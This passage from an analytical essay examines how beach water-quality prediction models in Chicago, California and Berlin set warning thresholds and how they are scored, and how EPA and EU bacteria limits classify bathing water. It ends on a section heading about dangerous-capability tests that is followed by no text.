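The definition of "unsafe" also changed. In 2015 and 2016, a beach-day counted as unsafe if a culture found too much *E. coli*. In 2017, the city paused its cultures and used the DNA test for enterococci. The two limits are supposed to represent the same health risk, but *Monitoring urban beaches with qPCR vs. culture measures of fecal indicator bacteria* found that Chicago water exceeded the *E. coli* limit 3.4 times as often as the enterococci limit. Even in water samples from the same place and morning, the two methods agreed only a little more than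 chance would predict. The pilot was predicting one kind of bacteria while the team scored it on another. This could have raised or lowered its sensitivity, and the published counts don't show which. Some of the rise from 3.4 to 11.2 percent may come from the new test.

Accuracy is still a poor guide to Chicago's models. Ferron, Shrestha and Silva (2026), in *Wave-driven resuspension as the dominant environmental predictor of enterococci at Chicago beaches*, built separate models for 18 beaches. Together these were 70 percent accurate, well below the pilot's 92.6 percent, but they caught 51 percent of exceedances. Ferron and colleagues used a stricter limit, so unsafe days were more common in their data, and a model that never warned would have been around 80 percent accurate. At Foster Beach, their model was 88 percent accurate but caught no exceedances. At 63rd Street, the model caught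 93 percent of exceedances by warning on nearly every day.

### A threshold inherited from the old model

Lucius and colleagues chose the new model's false-positive rate before its threshold. The older model had wrongly flagged 1.8 percent of safe beach-days across all the beaches in 2015 and 2016, so they held the new one to the same rate. For each past year, they found the predicted count that would produce false alarms on 1.8 percent of safe days, then averaged those counts. The live pilot issued a warning when the predicted count reached 381 colony-forming units per 100 milliliters, above the legal limit of 235. They say this threshold had best matched actual exceedances.

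Holding the false-positive rate fixed is a good way to compare two models, because neither can then gain sensitivity just by issuing more warnings. But the comparison doesn't establish how many warnings swimmers should get. The older model's false-positive rate resulted from formulas that rarely predicted high counts, and no study of the consequences of false alarms and missed unsafe days supported it.

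The team had evidence of what a looser threshold could achieve. *2016 Results*, another page of the project's records, gives counts from a test on 2015 and 2016 data at two settings:

| False-positive rate | Unsafe beach-days caught, of 228 | False alarms | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 53 | 28 | 23.2% | 65.4% |
| 4.9% | 83 | 76 | 36.4% | 52.2% |

Moving from the first setting to the second catches 30 more unsafe beach-days and adds 48 false alarms, or 1.6 false alarms for each extra catch. The first setting is better only if a miss is less than 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. That is a surprising assumption for a public health agency to make by default. It might be right, given how much Rabinovici and colleagues found swimmers lose from a typical closure, but someone should have had to justify it.

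Lucius and colleagues acknowledge "a lack of guidelines or studies on acceptable levels of false positives" and suggest that extra false alarms may be worthwhile if they keep people out of contaminated water, especially children and people with weak immune systems. They also ask for research on the economic cost of unnecessary warnings. They cite a study of that cost by Rabinovici and colleagues, but only for its point that models tend to miss exceedances.

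The validation results were also much better than the live ones. Lucius and colleagues forecast a sensitivity of 22 percent at the 1.8 percent false-positive rate, and the earlier test in the table gave 23.2 percent. At 22 percent, the model would have caught about 18 of the 80 unsafe beach-days in 2017 instead of nine. The actual false-positive rate was 2.0 percent, close to the target, so the threshold controlled false alarms about as planned, but sensitivity was about half the forecast.

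However, the 22 percent forecast was for a different design from the pilot's. Lucius and colleagues recommend sorting the beaches into five groups and testing one beach from each: Foster, North Avenue, Leone, 31st Street and South Shore. Of these five, only South Shore was also an input to the live pilot. In their abstract, they nonetheless attribute the pilot's 11.2 percent to "the model proposed in this paper." The recommended design may well be better, but the summer 2017 pilot did not test it.

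### Wrong names for the right numbers

The city's public summary reported a much larger success than the counts support. The City of Chicago's *Water quality advisories issued with 3 times more accuracy than previous model* gives the pilot a midseason "accuracy rate" of 12 percent, compared with 4 percent for the older model. These figures are sensitivities, since an accuracy of about 90 percent cannot triple.

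The journal article has a similar problem. According to its conclusions, the new model reduced "false positive rates by 59.2 percent", but that figure is the relative increase in precision, which rose from about 17 to 27 percent. At the same 14 beaches, the false-positive rate rose from 1.4 percent in 2015 and 2016 combined to 2.0 percent in 2017. The share of warnings that were false fell from 83 to 73 percent, a relative drop of only 12 percent.

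In 2017 the model raised only 24 false alarms but issued no advisory on 71 unsafe beach-days. Lucius and colleagues also mislabel those 71 misses, writing that the new approach led to 90 correct advisories and 71 incorrect ones. *2017 Results* contains the same mistake, so the error probably came from there. A manager who believed the sentence might raise the threshold to reduce unnecessary warnings, and the model would then miss even more unsafe days.

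The figures for earlier years have the same fault. The article attributes 184 incorrect advisories to the older model across all the beaches in 2015. The project's records for that year include roughly 1,300 safe beach-days, so 184 false alarms would be a false-positive rate of 14 percent. But the article reports a specificity of 98 percent, which means a false-positive rate of 2 percent. If the 184 are misses, the model caught 14 of 198 exceedances, which matches the reported sensitivity of 7 percent.

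For 2016, the article gives 12 correct advisories and, again, 184 incorrect ones. The project page gives 16 and 119, which add up to 135. Sixteen out of 135 is 11.9 percent, the sensitivity the article reports for that year, so the project page is almost certainly right and the second 184 looks like a copying error.

Only nine of the 90 correct advisories came from the model. The other 81 came from the five beaches with rapid tests, where the same test result triggered the advisory and determined whether it was correct. Testing those five beaches without using the model would have caught 81 of the season's 161 unsafe beach-days, or 50 percent. Adding the model raised this to 56 percent but also produced the 24 false alarms. The combined figure is what matters to swimmers, and it is far better than anything the older model achieved, but nearly all of the gain came from putting rapid tests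 at the beaches that were most often contaminated.

Readers can correct all these errors because the project published its raw counts. An evaluation that reports only percentages is harder to check and to combine with others. *Systematic review of predictive models of microbial water quality* (Heasley, Sanchez and colleagues, 2021) covered 53 studies of freshwater beach models, only 19 of which had measured accuracy. The studies' methods and performance measures varied so widely that the reviewers decided against pooling the results. Four counts from each study would have let them calculate every score in the Chicago table except AUC, which depends on the ranking of individual cases. Counts at several thresholds, like the two sets in *2016 Results*, would also let readers choose a threshold based on how serious they consider a miss.

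## California: moving the warning threshold

Lucius and colleagues held Chicago's pilot to a false-positive rate of about 2 percent to match the old model's. In California, beach managers and modelers were willing to accept false alarms on up to 20 percent of safe days. Modelers could then use threshold tuning, which means looking for the threshold that catches the most exceedances within that limit. Tuning needs no new data or new model, and in a 2017 trial tuned models caught far more exceedances than the state's usual practice did. A later study at two of the state's beaches shows that tuning can do little for a model that barely distinguishes safe days from unsafe ones.

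### From a probability to a warning

The models in *Know before you go* (Searcy and Boehm, 2022) estimate the probability that the water exceeds the state limit and, by default, issue a warning when it is at least 0.5. Where exceedances are rare, that probability may reach only 0.3 or 0.4 even on a bad day, so a model with accurate probabilities can go all summer without issuing a warning.

Tuning works like this:

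1. Fit the model to past summers and have it give every past day a probability.
2. Try many thresholds on those days, counting the catches and false alarms at each.
3. Throw out every threshold with a specificity below 80 percent.
4. Of the thresholds left, keep the one with the highest sensitivity.
5. Fix that threshold and score the model on later summers.

Suppose the past record has 100 days, of which 10 were over the limit, and the counts come out as follows:

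| Threshold | Exceedances caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 10% | 98% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 8 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.20 | 6 | 17 | 60% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 34 | 80% | 62% |

The rule picks 0.20. Compared with the default, the model now catches five more exceedances and raises 15 more false alarms.

Searcy and Boehm's *Supporting Information for "Know before you go"* bases the 80 percent floor on what beach managers and water-quality modelers in California found acceptable, and gives no cost estimate to support it. Using the same floor everywhere also implies that a miss is worse, relative to a false alarm, at some beaches than at others. In the example, lowering the threshold from 0.30 to 0.20 adds two catches and nine false alarms, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. At a beach with half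 as many exceedances and an equally good model, the same step would add about nine false alarms per extra catch. A miss would then have to be more than about nine times as bad to justify the step, but the rule would still lower the threshold.

A more direct approach is to choose the probability threshold. In a technical report on bacteria and rainfall, Marlborough District Council in New Zealand suggests a threshold such as 0.2 because swimmers' health is at stake. Under the cost formula, this treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. People can debate that ratio more easily than they can debate a specificity floor.

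### The 2017 trial

California's nowcasts grew out of a comparison of more than 700 models of five types, built for 25 beaches and described in *California Beach Water Quality Nowcasting* (Griffin, 2016). Linear regression, logistic regression and classification trees performed well after tuning. On average, the models caught 25 percent more poor-water days than day-old samples did. Griffin, who worked at the environmental group Heal the Bay, writes that they did so with "equivalent false negative results". That can't be right, because a model that catches more of the same bad days must miss fewer of them. Griffin probably meant false positives.

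According to Searcy and Boehm, Thoe and colleagues (2015) found that tuning alone raised the sensitivity of their logistic regressions on new data from 19 to 50 percent.

After a pilot at three beaches in 2015, the state paid for a wider system, and beach managers tried tuned nowcasts at ten beaches in the summer of 2017. The nowcasts had a median sensitivity of 0.5 and a median specificity of 0.87. The existing practice of relying on the latest sample had a median sensitivity of 0. Laboratories usually tested the water only about once a week, so the latest sample could be several days old. The nowcasts also provided predictions for an average of 140 days per beach when nobody took a sample.

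The sensitivities are based on very few exceedances. Searcy, the modeler at Heal the Bay, gave percentages for three of the beaches, and the catches in this table are calculated from them. The table leaves out two kinds of bacteria at Redondo Beach Pier that never exceeded their limits.

| Beach and bacteria | Exceedances | Caught by nowcast | Caught by persistence | Nowcast specificity | Persistence specificity |
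|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowell, fecal coliform | 11 | 8 | 7 | 67% | 73% |
| Cowell, enterococci | 1 | 0 | 0 | 92% | 96% |
| Redondo Beach Pier, fecal coliform | 2 | 1 | 0 | 87% | 91% |
| East Beach, total coliform | 2 | 2 | 0 | 93% | 93% |
| East Beach, fecal coliform | 1 | 0 | 0 | 83% | 97% |
| East Beach, enterococci | 1 | 1 | 0 | 83% | 97% |

At East Beach, the enterococci model has a sensitivity of 100 percent because it caught the season's only exceedance. It also warned on 17 percent of safe days, and random warnings at that rate would have about a one-in-six chance of achieving the same sensitivity. At Cowell, the only beach with a reasonable number of exceedances, the fecal coliform model caught one more than the persistence method did and raised one more false alarm.

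Stanford's *NowCasting Water Quality*, a page from the university team that helped develop the system, calls the models "more accurate than actual water sampling". They were more sensitive, but probably not more accurate at most beaches. In 2017, mean sensitivity was 0.46 for the nowcasts and 0.10 for persistence, while mean specificity was 0.86 for the nowcasts and 0.95 for persistence. At those averages, the nowcasts are more accurate only where more than 20 percent of samples exceed the limit. At a beach where 10 percent do, the nowcasts would be 82 percent accurate and persistence 86.5 percent. The nowcasts would also catch 3.6 more exceedances per 100 sampled days but raise 8.1 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than 2.25 times as bad as a false alarm.

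The gains shrank when the program expanded to 19 beaches in the summer of 2018. Mean sensitivity was 0.19, compared with 0.12 for persistence and the program's goal of at least 0.30 for each model. Specificity was 0.90, slightly higher than the year before. Sensitivity minus the false-positive rate fell from 0.32 to 0.09, so the models had become worse at distinguishing unsafe days from safe ones, as well as less likely to warn.

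### Forecasts that never warned

Searcy and Boehm wanted to warn swimmers up to three days ahead. They studied Cowell Beach in Santa Cruz and Huntington State Beach in Southern California (not the similarly named beach in Ohio), and modeled *E. coli* and enterococci separately. For each beach and type of bacteria, they used four types of model, three lead times and eight overlapping periods, for a total of 384 forecast models. Each period had six summers for training and the next two for testing.

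The study's methods text reverses the state limits, giving 104 for *E. coli* and 400 for enterococci. The California Code of Regulations sets single-sample limits of 104 enterococci and 400 fecal coliform bacteria, a group that includes *E. coli*, per 100 milliliters. The California Water Boards' *beaches program* page lists the same numbers. The error is probably only in the text, because enterococci exceeded their limit in 8 percent of test samples at Huntington State Beach and *E. coli* in 4 percent, which would be surprising if the study had used the looser limit for enterococci.

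At the default threshold of 0.5, the forecast models had a median sensitivity of 0.00, a median specificity of 0.92 and a median AUC of 0.58. At least half of the models predicted none of the exceedances in two summers. The persistence method also had a median sensitivity of 0.00, with a specificity of 0.95 and an AUC of 0.50.

The logistic regressions had a median sensitivity of 0.40, but they raised false alarms on about 31 percent of safe days. Anyone choosing a model by specificity would have picked the support vector machines, which had a median specificity of 1.00 because they predicted "safe" every time.

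Forecasts three days ahead did about as well as nowcasts built the same way, with a median loss of 0.04 in AUC. Searcy and Boehm take this as evidence that older weather and ocean measurements still carry useful information. They may be right, but the nowcasts were already so close to guessing that their AUC had little room to fall. About half the forecasts had exactly the same sensitivity as their matching nowcasts, which Searcy and Boehm attribute to many pairs having zero sensitivity.

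The results behind these medians are also very noisy, because each beach has few exceedances. With weekly sampling, two summers at Cowell give about 60 samples, of which roughly eight would exceed the *E. coli* limit. Huntington State has twice as many samples but only about five *E. coli* exceedances, so detecting one more raises a model's sensitivity there by about 20 percentage points.

### Tuning the failures

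Searcy and Boehm then tuned 80 of the models, 20 of each type, using the 80 percent floor. In the test summers, median sensitivity rose from 0.00 to 0.25 and median specificity fell from 0.93 to 0.78.

So the typical model fell just two points below the floor it had met in training. But a quarter of the models had a specificity of 0.72 or less, which means false alarms on at least 28 percent of safe days when the rule allowed 20. A threshold chosen to fit past days usually fits new ones a little worse. Conditions at Cowell had also changed, because the city had started routine sewer cleaning and netting had gone up to keep birds away. The floor gives modelers a target, but it doesn't guarantee managers that false alarms will stay within the limit next summer.

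Tuning sometimes raised the threshold instead of lowering it. The median tuned value was 0.363, but for a quarter of the models it was 0.542 or higher. At the default threshold, those models had issued too many warnings to meet the floor.

Searcy and Boehm conclude that the drop in specificity would likely be acceptable for beach management. Perhaps it would, but the tuned models don't offer much in return. A sign that went up on a random 22 percent of days would have a specificity of 0.78 and a sensitivity of 0.22, and the tuned medians are 0.78 and 0.25. At a beach with 100 exceedances in 1,000 sampled days, a model with those scores would catch 25 exceedances and raise 198 false alarms. The water would be over the limit on 11 percent of the days with a warning, compared with 10 percent of all days. (The two medians need not belong to the same model, so some models did better than this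 and others did worse.)

The support vector machines gained the most. Their median sensitivity rose from 0.00 to 0.32, with specificity at 0.78. They had already been ranking the days slightly better than chance, but this didn't show at the default threshold.

### What a threshold can't change

A threshold splits a ranked list of days in two. Moving the threshold changes how many days get a warning, but it doesn't change the order of the list, so the AUC stays the same. Tuning the threshold only selects a different point on the same curve of sensitivity against false-positive rate.

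A rough calculation shows how tight that limit is. If the model's scores for safe days and for unsafe days both follow bell curves of equal width, then

sensitivity = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(specificity)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With specificity at 80 percent, this gives:

| AUC | Where such a value occurs | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Guessing | 20% |
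| 0.58 | Median California forecast model | 29% |
| 0.67 | Median of 15 nowcast types in an earlier study that Searcy and Boehm cite | 41% |
| 0.75 | Chicago's 2017 pilot | 54% |
| 0.90 | A much stronger model | 83% |

Real scores won't follow bell curves exactly, but the tuned models caught 25 percent of exceedances, close to what the formula predicts for an AUC of 0.58. To catch half of all exceedances at the same floor, a model would need an AUC of about 0.72.

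A model's AUC can help show whether its threshold is to blame for poor warnings. Ferron and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each Chicago beach by maximizing the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, on data held back from training. At Foster Beach, the model then caught no exceedances in the test period, although its AUC was 0.80. The formula suggests that a model with that AUC could catch around 64 percent of exceedances at a specificity of 80 percent, so Foster's problem looks like a bad threshold. The held-back data made up 16 percent of the record, which at Foster would contain about six exceedances, too few to choose a threshold reliably. At 63rd Street, where the model warned on nearly every day, the AUC was 0.58, too low for any threshold to make the model good.

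Improving the curve itself takes better information. Chicago's pilot did this with same-day tests from neighboring beaches. Griffin reports that the California models that performed well were usually for beaches where contamination depends mainly on rainfall or stream flow, and rainfall is easy to measure. Beaches with worsening water quality or few exceedances were less likely to get a good model.

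### Other remedies for rare exceedances

Modelers often try to fix the imbalance between safe and unsafe days during training instead of afterward. One option is to replace accuracy with a score that gives both classes equal influence. Searcy and Boehm did this from the start for the California forecasts, using balanced accuracy to choose each model's variables and settings. The support vector machines still predicted "safe" every time, probably because balanced accuracy affected only the choice among candidates already fitted in the usual way. If every candidate always predicts "safe", they all get a balanced accuracy of 0.5, so the score can't be used to pick a better one.

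Reweighting changes how the model is fitted by counting each exceedance as *w* ordinary days. In a model flexible enough to fit the data well, this multiplies the predicted odds of an exceedance by *w*. A reweighted model with a threshold of 0.5 then warns on the same days as the original model with a threshold of 1/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 4, that threshold is 0.2, the value Marlborough suggests. A simpler model may rank the days somewhat differently after reweighting, for better or worse, but most of the effect is the same as lowering the threshold.

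Resampling changes the training set so that the numbers of safe and unsafe days are closer. Undersampling discards safe days, oversampling repeats unsafe ones, and SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates artificial unsafe days by interpolating between similar real ones. These methods are common in water-quality work. In *Machine learning methods for imbalanced data set for prediction of faecal contamination*, Bourel, Segura and colleagues (2021) tested several on beach data and found such treatment essential for better sensitivity. In *Predicting Surface Water Bacteria Levels Using Transfer Learning and Domain Adaptation*, Elahi, Shumway and colleagues (2024) describe a Hong Kong study that combined many classifiers, each trained on a different balanced sample. Elahi and colleagues dealt with rarity in their own San Diego data by leaving out the beaches with the lowest bacteria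 counts, so their results are weak evidence about places where exceedances are rarest.

Lowering an untreated model's threshold from 0.5 would also raise its sensitivity, so a treated model is better compared with an untreated one whose threshold has been tuned. The best evidence on that comparison comes from medicine. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a 2022 study of logistic regression in which undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not raise the AUC, and improved the balance between sensitivity and specificity only as much as moving the threshold did. A 2024 study of 1,566 models on four health databases likewise found that random resampling generally didn't improve the ranking of patients.

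Unlike tuning, resampling also distorts the probabilities, because it changes the base rate that the model learns. If 5 percent of days are over the limit and a modeler trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe days, the model will output a risk of 68 percent for a day with a true risk of 10 percent. A manager who applied a 0.2 threshold to these inflated figures would close the beach at a true risk of about 1.3 percent.

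How much this matters depends on the method. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) compared methods on five public datasets, using the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. SMOTE widened the gap by only 0.009, and Liu judges that its better ranking usually made up for this, which conflicts with the medical results. Random undersampling was far worse. On a dataset with 70 common cases for every rare one, it widened the gap from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because so little training data remained. Undersampling would also leave little beach data. Six summers at Huntington State give roughly 360 samples, and if 4 percent of them exceed the *E. coli* limit, a fully balanced training set would contain about 28.

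Recalibration, which refits the probabilities to observed frequencies, reduced the error by up to 66 percent in Liu's tests. The odds correction for a changed base rate also fixed the probabilities after undersampling, but not after SMOTE, because the synthetic days SMOTE adds change what an unsafe day looks like as well as how common it is. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations in which recalibration couldn't always undo the damage. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a study of clinical risk models, advises against routine rebalancing when the goal is a trustworthy probability. A beach manager who has to weigh a miss against a false alarm needs such a probability, so tuning an ordinary model is the safer choice.

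Some recent studies still leave the threshold at 0.5. Anderson, Jones and Hruby (2026) used it for two Iowa rivers in *Turbidity and streamflow as real-time indicators of microbial risk for aquatic recreators*. They report accuracies of 82 to 98 percent and sensitivities of 6.8 to 68 percent, and warn that the accuracy figures are misleading. At their Des Moines River site, only 2.1 percent of samples exceeded the looser of two limits, so a model that never issued a warning would have been 97.9 percent accurate.

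Resampling can also inflate a model's test scores. *Predicting the occurrence of Salmonella, Escherichia coli, and pathogenic E. coli* (2026), a study of three farm ponds in Georgia, used SMOTE because undersampling would have left too little data, and it acknowledges that SMOTE can make weak classifiers in particular look better than they are. The remedy is to resample only the training data and score the model on real days in their original proportions.

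## Where regulators draw the line for unsafe water

All the scores in the beach cases depend on a legal limit. Chicago issued an advisory when a sample's *E. coli* count reached 235 per 100 milliliters. With a different limit, the same water would have had more or fewer unsafe days. Regulators must also choose whether to limit the average of many samples, the share of samples that may be high, or any single sample. One severe day affects compliance with each kind of limit very differently.

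### Three limits from one curve

EPA's *Recreational Water Quality Criteria* of 2012 offers states all three. For *E. coli* per 100 milliliters, they are:

- A geometric mean of no more than 126 in any 30 days. (The geometric mean is the average of the counts' logarithms, converted back to an ordinary number.)
- No more than 10 percent of samples above 410 in the same 30 days.
- A "beach action value" of 235. After any single sample above it, a state can post a warning and leave it up until a later sample comes in below.

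Water must meet the 126 and 410 limits to count as fit for swimming. The 235 value is an optional tool for daily decisions.

All three numbers describe the same hypothetical beach. The logarithms of bacteria counts roughly follow a bell curve, and in EPA's early beach studies the standard deviation for *E. coli* was 0.40. At a beach with a geometric mean of 126, the average logarithm is 2.10, so

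90th percentile = 10^(2.10 + 1.28 × 0.40) ≈ 410,

75th percentile = 10^(2.10 + 0.67 × 0.40) ≈ 235.

A beach whose geometric mean is right at the limit will therefore have a quarter of its samples above 235. For this reason, EPA cautions that requiring the water never to exceed a single-sample value is much stricter than it sounds. A beach with the same variability would need a geometric mean of about 28 to have only 1 sample in 100 above 235.

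EPA estimates that water at these limits causes 36 stomach illnesses per 1,000 swimmers. States can instead choose a stricter set of 100, 320 and 190, which corresponds to 32 illnesses per 1,000. In 1986 EPA put the illness rate for the same geometric mean of 126 at 8 per 1,000. The 2012 estimate is higher because the newer studies counted diarrhea without fever, which the older definition usually left out, and followed swimmers for a few more days.

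The limit of 126 is older than either estimate and, like Chicago's false-positive rate, was largely carried over from an earlier one. Government studies had found a detectable health effect at about 2,300 total coliforms, a broad group of bacteria, per 100 milliliters. In 1968 an advisory committee converted that figure to 400 fecal coliforms and halved it to 200. In 1986 EPA converted the 200 to 126 *E. coli*, using the ratio between the two kinds of bacteria at the beaches it had studied, and then estimated the illness rate. In 2012 the agency noted that this rate has "a history of acceptance by the public".

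### One severe day in a month of samples

Suppose a beach manager takes eight samples in a month and gets *E. coli* counts of 40, 60, 30, 80, 50, 9,000, 70 and 45. The table shows how the month rates, and how it would rate if the manager had taken eight more samples with a count of 50 each.

| Limit | Eight samples | Sixteen samples |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of 126 or less | 97, pass | 70, pass |
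| No more than 10% of samples above 410 | 12.5%, fail | 6.3%, pass |
| Warning after any sample above 235 | Warning | Warning |

The severe day barely raises the geometric mean. With eight samples, that day's count could have reached about 70,000 before the geometric mean went over 126. The ordinary average of the eight is already 1,172. EPA acknowledges that the geometric mean is not sensitive to spikes, so it also recommends the 410 limit.

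The severe day breaks the 410 limit when there are eight samples but not when there are sixteen. Under that limit, a count of 9,000 also has the same effect as a count of 411. Only the single-sample limit depends on that day's result alone, much as one clear demonstration can be enough to cross an AI developer's capability threshold. But a manager who samples once a week, the minimum EPA recommends, has a one-in-seven chance of sampling on the day of a one-day spill.

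### Europe's four-year percentiles

The European Union's bathing water law, *Directive 2006/7/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), sorts beaches into four classes using high percentiles of their bacteria counts. A river or lake is "excellent" if its 95th percentile for *E. coli* is no more than 500 per 100 milliliters, and "good" if it is no more than 1,000. The "sufficient" class uses the 90th percentile, with a limit of 900, and anything worse is "poor". A beach must also meet separate limits for enterococci.

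Authorities calculate the percentiles from the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of the logarithms of the counts:

90th percentile = 10^(*μ* + 1.282*σ*),

95th percentile = 10^(*μ* + 1.65*σ*).

Unlike the American 10 percent rule, this formula reflects how bad the worst sample was, because an extreme count raises both *μ* and *σ*. It uses data from the last four bathing seasons, with as few as four samples a season.

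At that minimum, an authority classifies a beach on 16 samples. If the 16 counts in the example had come from four seasons at a European lake, the 95th percentile would be about 610, and the lake would be rated "good" for *E. coli*. Without the sample of 9,000, the 95th percentile would be about 73 and the rating would be "excellent".

### When a bad sample doesn't count

The directive often allows an authority to leave such a sample out, because it can disregard samples taken during short-term pollution, such as sewage overflows after heavy rain. To do so, the authority must have a surveillance and early warning system that keeps swimmers out of the water through warnings or bans, and it must be working to reduce the causes of the pollution. It must also take another sample to confirm that the episode is over.

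An authority can disregard up to 15 percent of the samples scheduled over the four seasons, or one sample per season, whichever is greater. For a beach with 16 scheduled samples, one per season is greater, so the authority can disregard four, or 25 percent. The "sufficient" class is supposed to allow counts above 900 no more than one time in ten. The authority can therefore disregard a larger share of the samples than the 10 percent tail that the percentile is supposed to measure.

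The rule is defensible because the class should describe the water people swim in, and if a warning kept them out after a storm, that day's sample comes from water that hardly anyone touched. The rule also rewards authorities for building warning systems, since without one they have to count their worst samples. With only 16 samples, it is also largely luck whether one falls on a stormy day.

But this case depends on the warnings working. Surfrider Foundation Europe, a campaign group, notes in *Views on the future of Directive 2006/7/EC* (2025) that many respondents to a public consultation found beach signs unclear or inconsistent, and that pollution updates were sometimes out of date. It also argues that governments have concentrated on keeping swimmers away from pollution and failed to tackle its causes. The directive requires both, but warning systems usually cost less than new sewers.

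The rule can also mislead people who use the class to choose a beach for next month. A beach where the water is always clean and a beach that closes after every storm can both be rated "excellent". Publishing the class with and without the disregarded samples would preserve the incentive to warn swimmers and still show them how often the water is bad.

### Too few samples to classify a beach

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) advised the European Commission to raise the minimum number of water samples from four a season to 20. Its experts calculated that authorities might put beaches in the wrong class 15 to 20 percent of the time with 16 samples, but less than 5 percent of the time with 80. Swimmers at a "poor" beach wrongly classed as "good" would face a risk of stomach illness above 8.4 percent, instead of the 3 to 5 percent expected at a "good" beach. WHO also recommended using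 the 95th percentile for every class, because the current mix of percentiles is confusing and hard to justify.

The EU minimum is still generally four water samples per bathing season. The European Environment Agency (EEA) reports that 85 percent of the EU's 22,010 bathing sites were "excellent" in 2025 and 96 percent were at least "sufficient". Only 47 percent of river sites across the EU, Albania and Switzerland were "excellent". The EU had 324 "poor" sites, or 1.5 percent. If another 2 percent of all EU sites were "poor" but had wrongly received a better class, they would outnumber the known "poor" sites.

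The law looks unlikely to change soon. The European Commission has completed its review of the directive and found it effective in protecting swimmers' health, though with room for more protection, according to its *Bathing water* page. The Commission plans to work with governments to carry out the existing rules. According to Surfrider Foundation Europe, it intends to make targeted updates rather than a full revision.

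### Berlin's warning at 10 percent

The directive requires early warnings at beaches prone to short-term pollution but doesn't specify what bacteria count or probability should trigger one. Seis, Zamzow and colleagues (2018), in *On the implementation of reliable early warning systems at European bathing waters*, derived a threshold from the definition of "poor" water, which is a more than 10 percent chance of a sample above 900. They proposed a warning on any day when a model predicts a chance above 10 percent.

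Under the cost formula, a 10 percent threshold treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. Nobody seems to have chosen that ratio, either in the law or in the study. The threshold comes from a rule for classifying beaches, whereas the thresholds for California's tuned models came from a limit on false alarms. One advantage of the 10 percent threshold is that, if the model's probabilities are right, the water will exceed 900 on no more than 10 percent of the days without a warning, so those days as a group would qualify as at least "sufficient".

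Seis and colleagues tested the idea at a beach on the River Havel, downstream of central Berlin and its roughly 170 sewer overflow outlets. Their models predicted *E. coli* from river flow and recent rainfall, and most also used discharges from a wastewater plant. The predictions were so uncertain that the best model would trigger a warning once its median estimate passed about 150, a sixth of the 900 limit. Some earlier European models triggered a warning only when the best estimate reached 900, when the chance of exceeding the limit is already about 50 percent.

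Such warnings are hard to score against single samples. If a model correctly predicts a 20 percent chance of an exceedance, the warning will look like a false alarm four times out of five. A sample can also miss pollution that arrives a few hours later. Seis and colleagues therefore checked the models' coverage, which is the share of new samples that fall within the predicted ranges. About 95 percent of samples should be below the predicted 95th percentile for their day, and about 90 percent below the 90th.

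Researchers fitted nine models to 74 routine samples from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on 40 samples from 2016 and 2017. A model passed the coverage test if at least 36 of the 40 samples were below its predicted 95th percentiles, at least 36 were inside its 95 percent ranges, and at least 34 were below its 90th percentiles. These thresholds allowed for chance. Two models had already failed a check of their statistical assumptions, and three of the other seven passed the coverage test.

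Among the Berlin models, the one that explained the most variation in the data used to build it had the worst coverage, and the one with the best coverage explained the second least. WHO recommends that beach models explain at least 50 to 60 percent of the variation, a standard the median Great Lakes model would fail. The Berlin result suggests that this standard is risky unless modelers measure the explained variation on new data.

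Coverage has its own serious weakness. A model that predicted the same enormous range every day could pass, even though it couldn't distinguish a storm from a dry week, because the test only penalizes ranges that are too narrow or too low. Seis and colleagues call coverage a minimum requirement. They also compared the predictions with 118 samples that automatic samplers collected after rain, most of them over 12 hours.

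These samples showed that the official class could be badly wrong. In 2017 the beach was rated "excellent" because routine samples from 2013 to 2016 had mostly shown low counts. That summer Berlin had more than twice its usual rain, and the automatic samplers recorded *E. coli* counts of up to 100,000 per 100 milliliters, more than 100 times the limit for "sufficient". Even weekly routine sampling missed the contamination.

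The best model would have rated the water "poor" during most of the polluted periods. But three times it predicted "sufficient" or better while the automatic samples were above 900. Two of those times, heavy rain had fallen that day, but the model used only rain from previous days. Adding same-day rain didn't help, because the older data contained too little information about such events. Seis and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so the study doesn't show how many days of safe swimming the 10 percent threshold would rule out.

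### What the limits measure

Most strains of the indicator bacteria don't cause illness themselves, so even a perfect forecast of the bacteria count would not be a forecast of illness. Between 2003 and 2009, EPA enrolled 54,250 people at nine beaches to see how well the indicators tracked illness. Swimmers got sick more often on days when cultured enterococci were above the 1986 limits, but across the full range of counts the relationship was weak and not statistically significant. The faster DNA test tracked illness better. The study didn't include cultured *E. coli*, and WHO considers the health evidence for *E. coli* weaker than that for enterococci.

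At two Great Lakes beaches in the EPA study, the recommended limit did not clearly separate safer days from riskier ones. The limit for the geometric mean of enterococci is 35 per 100 milliliters. At Silver Beach, swimmers had 19.8 more stomach illnesses per 1,000 people than non-swimmers on days when the count averaged 7, and 16.3 more on days when it averaged 107. At West Beach, the excess was 58 per 1,000 on days averaging less than 2, and 72.2 on days averaging 110. Some of this variation is chance, since each figure comes from a few hundred to about a thousand swimmers. But a model that flagged all the Silver Beach days above 35, and only those days, would have had perfect sensitivity and specificity without identifying the days when swimmers were most likely to get sick.

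The source of the bacteria probably explains part of the difference between beaches. According to EPA, contamination from cattle may be about as dangerous as human sewage, while contamination from some other animals is much less dangerous. At Mission Bay in California, where most of the pollution did not come from humans, swimmers had more diarrhea and skin rashes than non-swimmers, but their illness rates were unrelated to the usual indicator counts. EPA applies the same limits whatever the source, because it doesn't think scientists can yet reliably tell the sources apart nationwide.

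Other hazards don't come from feces. Surfrider Foundation Europe points out that Dutch authorities have closed some bathing areas as a precaution against PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals that a bacteria count can't detect.

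## Dangerous-capability tests and the decision to rule a danger out

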